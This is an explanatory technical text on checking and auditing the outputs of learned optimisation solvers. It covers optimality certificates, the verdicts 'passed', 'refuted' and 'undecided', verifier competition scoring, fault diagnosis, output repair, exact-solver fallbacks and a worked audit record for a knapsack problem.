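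Drawing more samples can show that a solution isn't unique, but it can't prove that it is. Chen and colleagues drew 20 samples from their Energy-Based Reasoner for each of a set of partly filled N-Queens boards. The samples covered 98.1% of the distinct solutions on eight-by-eight boards and 92.0% on ten-by-ten boards, where an earlier model reached 57.5%. These are good results for a learned model, but some solutions never appeared. If a second solution turns up in 5% of samples, 20 independent samples miss it 36% of the time.

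### Why this answer and not an equal one?

Suppose the packing problem has a fourth item, D, with the same value and weight as C. Selecting A and D then gives energy −16, the same as selecting A and C, so a proof of optimality applies to both. If C and D belong to different people, the owner of D may want to know why C went into the bag. The reason may be that the program considers items in alphabetical order, which nobody can discover from the output.

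The modeller can make the choice checkable by writing down a rule for ties. If the rule is to prefer the item submitted first, the auditor compares the submission times of C and D. If many answers tie, the auditor needs a proof that no equally good answer ranks higher under the rule, which takes another solve with an extra constraint.

A lottery is a common alternative, but the winning answer can't prove that the lottery was fair, because fairness depends on the chance each tied answer had of being chosen. The organisers can publish the list of tied answers and the rule for selecting one by number before they draw the number in public. Observers can then check the draw as well as the answer.

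### When a search finds nothing

A failed search usually does not show that no solution exists. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model gave wrong grids for 45% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, although all of those puzzles have solutions. Iyengar reports that SWE-bench Verified has 26 problems, out of 500, that none of 175 programming systems resolved, although human programmers had already fixed the software faults the benchmark was made from.

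After 1,000 independent failures on one input, an auditor can be 95% confident that a single run of the search succeeds on that input less than 0.3% of the time. That may be a good reason to stop searching, but there may still be an answer that the search can never reach.

Showing that no answer exists requires a proof that the constraints are inconsistent. If they are linear, a suitable sum of them is enough. For example, x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1 add up to x + y ≤ 2, which contradicts x + y ≥ 3. For two-colourings the proof is an odd cycle, and for problems with whole numbers it may be a long log of cases. A search that finds no answer proves that none exists if it covered every case, which a checker can confirm from the log.

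### Justified but unexplained

One objection to judging outputs this way is that a certificate can fail to explain the output to the people it affects. Residents of a town that loses its factory may accept that no cheaper plan exists and still feel that nobody has told them why. The standard reply is that finding an answer is separate from justifying it. In 1938, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach called these the context of discovery and the context of justification. The chemist August Kekulé said that a daydream about a snake biting its tail gave him the ring structure of benzene. Chemists accepted the structure because it fitted their experiments, and the dream was not evidence for or against it.

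The reply is right about claims that a sound check covers. Knowing that a descent went from −1.5 to −1.1 and then to −0.947 doesn't help anyone decide whether −0.947 is the lowest point. The history doesn't satisfy the town either, because a list of the plans a search considered doesn't give a reason for closing a factory.

The town wants a comparison, which another solve can provide. In the packing problem, someone may ask why B is not in the bag. The best selection that includes B is B and C, with energy −13, which is 3 higher than the energy of A and C. This answer depends only on the problem, not on which search found A and C. Similarly, the planners can require the factory to stay open and report how much worse the best such plan would be.

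The objection is stronger when the proof is hard to follow. For Jeroslow's puzzle of the 51 items, a proof by cases can need 67 million of them, whereas noticing that the total is always even settles it at once. Both arguments prove the claim, but only the second shows why it is true. McConnell and colleagues asked that users be able to understand why a valid certificate proves its claim. A proof log can meet that requirement if readers understand its rules, even if its millions of lines give them no insight into why the claim is true.

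When the energy is learned, the comparison can show that keeping the factory open would raise the energy by 3, but not why training produced an energy that penalizes keeping it open. A full explanation also requires studying the model and its training data.

How the search found an output also matters to a developer who has to repair the program or predict its future performance. Ren and Liu's experiment with renamed digits showed that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model would fail on some puzzles it could have solved if their digits had been renamed. Checking a single finished grid could not have revealed this, although the experiment didn't show whether any particular grid was right.

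## What to do when an output fails or cannot be settled

A check on a claim about an output returns one of three verdicts: "passed" if it proves the claim true, "refuted" if it proves the claim false, and "undecided" if it does neither because the bound is too loose or time ran out. One output can receive different verdicts on different claims.

The packing problem with a capacity of 10 shows why "undecided" has to be a separate verdict. Before the split into cases, the bound shows only that no selection is worth more than 19. Suppose one search returns A and B, worth 17, and another returns A and C, worth 16. Both selections fit, and the bound does not settle whether either is the best. In fact, A and B is the best selection, so reporting "undecided" as "passed" would be wrong for A and C, and reporting it as "refuted" would be wrong for A and B.

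| Claim | Proof that it is true | Proof that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The output is feasible | Every residual is exactly zero | At least one residual is certainly above zero |
| The output is within a stated gap of the best | A lower bound no further than the gap below the output's energy | A feasible answer that is better by more than the gap |
| The output is the best | A lower bound equal to the output's energy | Any feasible answer with lower energy |

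*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring in a yearly competition for verifiers, which try to prove properties of a neural network, such as that no tiny change to an image alters how the network classifies it. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong verdict, and scores zero for "unknown" or a timeout. If two verifiers disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a valid counterexample.

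Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only within a tolerance, so two contradictory verdicts could both count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to meet its conditions exactly. If the network's output meets its conditions only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the verifier that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the counterexample to penalise a verifier that reported a proof.

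A verifier can leave many cases undecided. In one set of tests that Ladner and colleagues describe, the strongest verifier reached its 1,000-second time limit on 2,994 of 60,000 checks. For one of the six networks tested, it proved the property for 60.28% of the images and timed out on 14.33%. The property therefore holds for between 60.28% and 74.61% of the images, and an honest report gives both bounds.

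Leaving the undecided cases out of the statistics can also mislead. Pandey (2026), in *The Refutation Gap*, looked for the smallest circuits that perform certain calculations, and for proofs that no smaller circuits exist. A draft reported how often a quick method found the smallest circuit, counting only the cases the solver had settled. But the further the quick method was from the best circuit, the more steps the solver needed and the more likely it was to run out of time. The true rate over all cases lay in a range that did not include the draft's figure.

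The same draft said that four proofs could not be checked within 150 seconds. An audit re-ran them from the saved files and all four passed, one in 91 seconds. The program had stopped that check after 123 seconds because that was all that remained of an overall time budget. An "undecided" verdict should therefore come with its reason and the time the check actually had. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, a 2025 comparison of verifiers, more than half of the inconclusive verdicts came near the 900-second limit, but almost a third came within the first few seconds. More time might settle the late ones, but it is unlikely to help where a verifier stopped almost immediately.

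### Finding the fault

If an output fails, the next step is to find which part of the system caused the failure. For convex energies, Roketlishvili and colleagues use several measurements to distinguish failures caused by an unfinished search, a loose relaxation and an unstable decoder.

The projected-gradient residual shows whether the search had finished. It is

r = ‖y − Π(y − η∇E(y))‖ / η,

where y is the final relaxed answer, η is a step size, and Π moves a point to the nearest allowed relaxed answer. In words, the auditor takes one more gradient step, moves the result back into the allowed region, and divides the distance travelled by the step size. For (x − 2)² with x ≤ 1 and η = 0.05, a search that stopped at x = 0.9 would next step to 1.01, which Π moves back to 1. The residual is 0.1/0.05 = 2, so the search had not finished. At x = 1, the step leads to 1.1 and Π returns it to 1,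 so the residual is 0.

If the residual is small, the auditor compares the lowest relaxed energy with the lowest energy of any discrete answer. The difference is the relaxed-to-discrete gap, and a large gap means the relaxation is loose. If the gap is small, the decoder is the likely cause when either the energy rises sharply on decoding or the top-two gap is small.

In the packing problem with a capacity of 10, the best relaxed answer takes all of A, all of C and half of B, with energy −19.5. The decoder rounds this down to A and C, which raises the energy by 3.5 to −16. The best feasible selection has energy −17, so 2.5 of that rise comes from the relaxation and the other 1 from the decoder. Item B is half taken and half left, so its top-two gap is zero, which also warns that the decoder's choice is arbitrary.

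These measurements don't show whether the energy itself is wrong. To test this, Roketlishvili and colleagues compare three minima on small instances: the lowest energy among all relaxed answers, among all discrete answers, and among the valid discrete answers. A 3-SAT formula with 20 variables has about a million settings, so a program can evaluate them all. Suppose the three minima are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.9, and a finished search decodes to an output with energy 1.5.

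| Difference | Size | Source of the error | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest discrete minus lowest relaxed | 0.2 | Relaxation | A tighter relaxation, or splitting into cases |
| Lowest valid minus lowest discrete | 0.7 | Model | Retraining, or an exact solver that uses the written rules |
| Decoded output minus lowest discrete | 0.3 | Decoder | A different decoder, or repair |

Here the model error matters most, because some invalid answer has a lower energy than every valid one. Even a perfect search with a perfect decoder would return an invalid answer.

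### Searching again

It makes sense to continue the search if the residual is large, and to restart it if new starts lead to better outputs. Roketlishvili and colleagues report a case where restarting works and one where it barely does. They kept the lowest-energy result in both.

| Searches per problem | Valid eight-queens boards | 3-SAT formulas fully solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 66.0% |
| 2 | 19% | 67.0% |
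| 8 | 51% | 67.9% |
| 64 | 100% | 69.7% |

If the 3-SAT searches failed independently and a correct result always had the lowest energy, two searches would solve about 88% of the formulas instead of 67%. So either the searches tend to fail on the same formulas, or a wrong result often has lower energy than a correct one. The auditor can find out which by testing all 64 results against the written clauses. If a result satisfies every clause, it solves the formula, whatever its energy. If none does, another 64 searches are unlikely to help much.

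### Repairing the output

Repair changes a failed output just enough to make it feasible. For continuous quantities, the usual method is projection, which moves the output to the nearest feasible point. If the limit is x ≤ 1, projection moves 1.01 to 1. For discrete outputs, a program makes local changes, such as removing items from an overweight bag until it is within the weight limit.

In *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the downside of repairing outputs. Their system, FALCON, uses a language model rather than an energy-based model to propose solutions to planning problems, but repair works the same way on its outputs. For the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, the repair program deletes repeated visits and inserts each missing city where it adds little distance. For delivery routes,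 it also splits any route that exceeds a vehicle's capacity.

| Problem | Repair | Feasible | Average gap to reference solutions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | No | 94% | 0.89% | 6.1 s |
| Travelling salesman | Yes | 100% | 0.92% | 6.3 s |
| Delivery routes | No | 85% | 3.41% | 6.5 s |
| Delivery routes | Yes | 100% | 3.52% | 6.8 s |

Repair made every output feasible with little loss of quality and little added time. The averages understate the loss for repaired outputs, because most outputs needed no repair. If the 3.41% covers only the feasible delivery plans, the repaired ones had an average gap of about 4.1%. The times are useful mainly for comparison, since another table in the same preprint gives 12.8 seconds for the full system on the travelling-salesman problem.

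Liu and colleagues also prove that repairing a violation of size v raises the energy by at most L × α × v, where α is the most that repair changes the output per unit of violation, and L is the most that the energy rises per unit of change. This favours repair when violations are small. But this limit is relative to the failed output's energy, so it doesn't show how far the repaired output is from the best one.

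The checker has to test any repaired output from the beginning, because a repair can fix one violation and cause another. For instance, splitting an overloaded route may require more vehicles than the company owns. Liu and colleagues guarantee 100% feasibility, but they define a repair program as one that always returns a feasible answer, and a given piece of code may not meet that definition.

Other repair methods give weaker guarantees. *Only Project Once* (2026) compares several and counts an output as feasible if it meets every constraint within a tolerance, typically 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴, which is at least 100 times looser than Gurobi's default. *Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections* (2026) trains a network that does the projection in under a millisecond. Its feasibility rates are high, but no individual output is guaranteed to be feasible. In one of the paper's tests,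 homeomorphic projection, an older learned method, produced feasible outputs only about three quarters of the time.

After a repair, the old energy and residuals no longer apply. A valid lower bound does, because it covers every feasible answer.

### Using an exact solver or another fallback

An exact solver is the natural choice if the relaxation is loose or the learned energy is wrong, provided someone can write down the rules and the real objective. It is slow, but it only handles the cases that fail. On the knapsack problem of Triantafyllou and Papathanasiou, the learned method took 3.56 seconds on average and the exact solver took 525. If one case in ten went to the exact solver, the average would be about 56 seconds, excluding the checks, which is still about nine times faster than solving every case exactly.

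The exact solver may also run out of time, so the system needs a fallback. *CASP* (Li and Hai, 2026) describes a design that includes one. A learned model proposes parts of the search space to ignore, each with a certificate, and a checker discards every proposal whose certificate fails. A solver then searches the space left after the accepted proposals are applied. If this smaller problem is infeasible or the solver exceeds its time limit, the system runs a conventional algorithm with a known guarantee, for example that the objective value of its answer is at most twice the minimum.

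A bad prediction can therefore waste time, but it can't make the answer worse than the guarantees allow. Li and Hai tested the same predictions without the checker. On problems unlike those in training, the unchecked version lost up to 26% of the optimum, while the checked version lost nothing.

### Withholding the answer

If no response produces an output that passes, the system can decline to answer or refer the case to a person. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes methods that train a second component to decide when to do this. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that forcing a system that judges scientific claims to answer every query produced the highest risk of error on both datasets and with every model.

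Whether to withhold an answer depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a correct answer gains b, a wrong one loses c and no answer scores zero, answering has a higher expected score than withholding only when the chance of being correct is above c/(b + c). In the competition, a correct answer gains 10 and a wrong one loses 150, so the threshold is 150/160, or about 94%.

Sometimes people need an answer even if nobody has proved that it is the best possible, as when a hospital needs a staff rota. If the output is feasible, the system can release it without claiming that it is optimal.

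### A completed audit record

An audit record lets another person repeat the check and see what the verdict depends on. The record below is for the packing problem with a capacity of 10, where the output was A and B.

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Problem | A: value 10, weight 5. B: value 7, weight 4. C: value 6, weight 3. Capacity 10 |
| Output | A and B, as the user received it |
| Energy | Reported: −17. Recomputed: −10 − 7 = −17 |
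| Capacity residual | 0, because 5 + 4 = 9 |
| Whole-number residuals | A: 0. B: 0. C: 0 |
| Tolerance | None; exact whole-number arithmetic |
| Bound before splitting | −19.5, which rounds to −19. Gap: 2 |
| Bound after splitting into four cases | −17. Gap: 0 |
| Verdict on feasibility | Passed |
| Verdict on being the best selection | Undecided before splitting, passed after it |
| Not tested | Whether the values reflect what the hiker needs |

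The verdicts rest on these assumptions:

- The values, weights and capacity in the record match the original problem.
- The bag has no other limits, such as volume.
- There is one of each item, and the hiker can't take part of an item.
- The four cases cover every possible selection.
- The checker and the computer that ran it worked correctly.

Rounding the first bound to −19 also assumes that all values are whole numbers, but the final bound doesn't need this.

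The record can also include how much an assumption could change without affecting the verdict. A and B are the best selection for any capacity of at least 9 but less than 12, so a small error in the capacity would not matter. A capacity of 8.9 would make the output infeasible, and a capacity of 12 would allow all three items.

For larger problems, the record should include the certificates. In Pandey's example, a circuit with eight gates has two. One proves that the circuit works, and the other, a 0.91-megabyte file, proves that seven gates are not enough. An independent checker, drat-trim, confirmed the second in 0.24 seconds. Pandey notes that the reader still has to trust drat-trim, which nobody has formally verified, and the argument that the logical formula given to the solver correctly describes the circuit problem.
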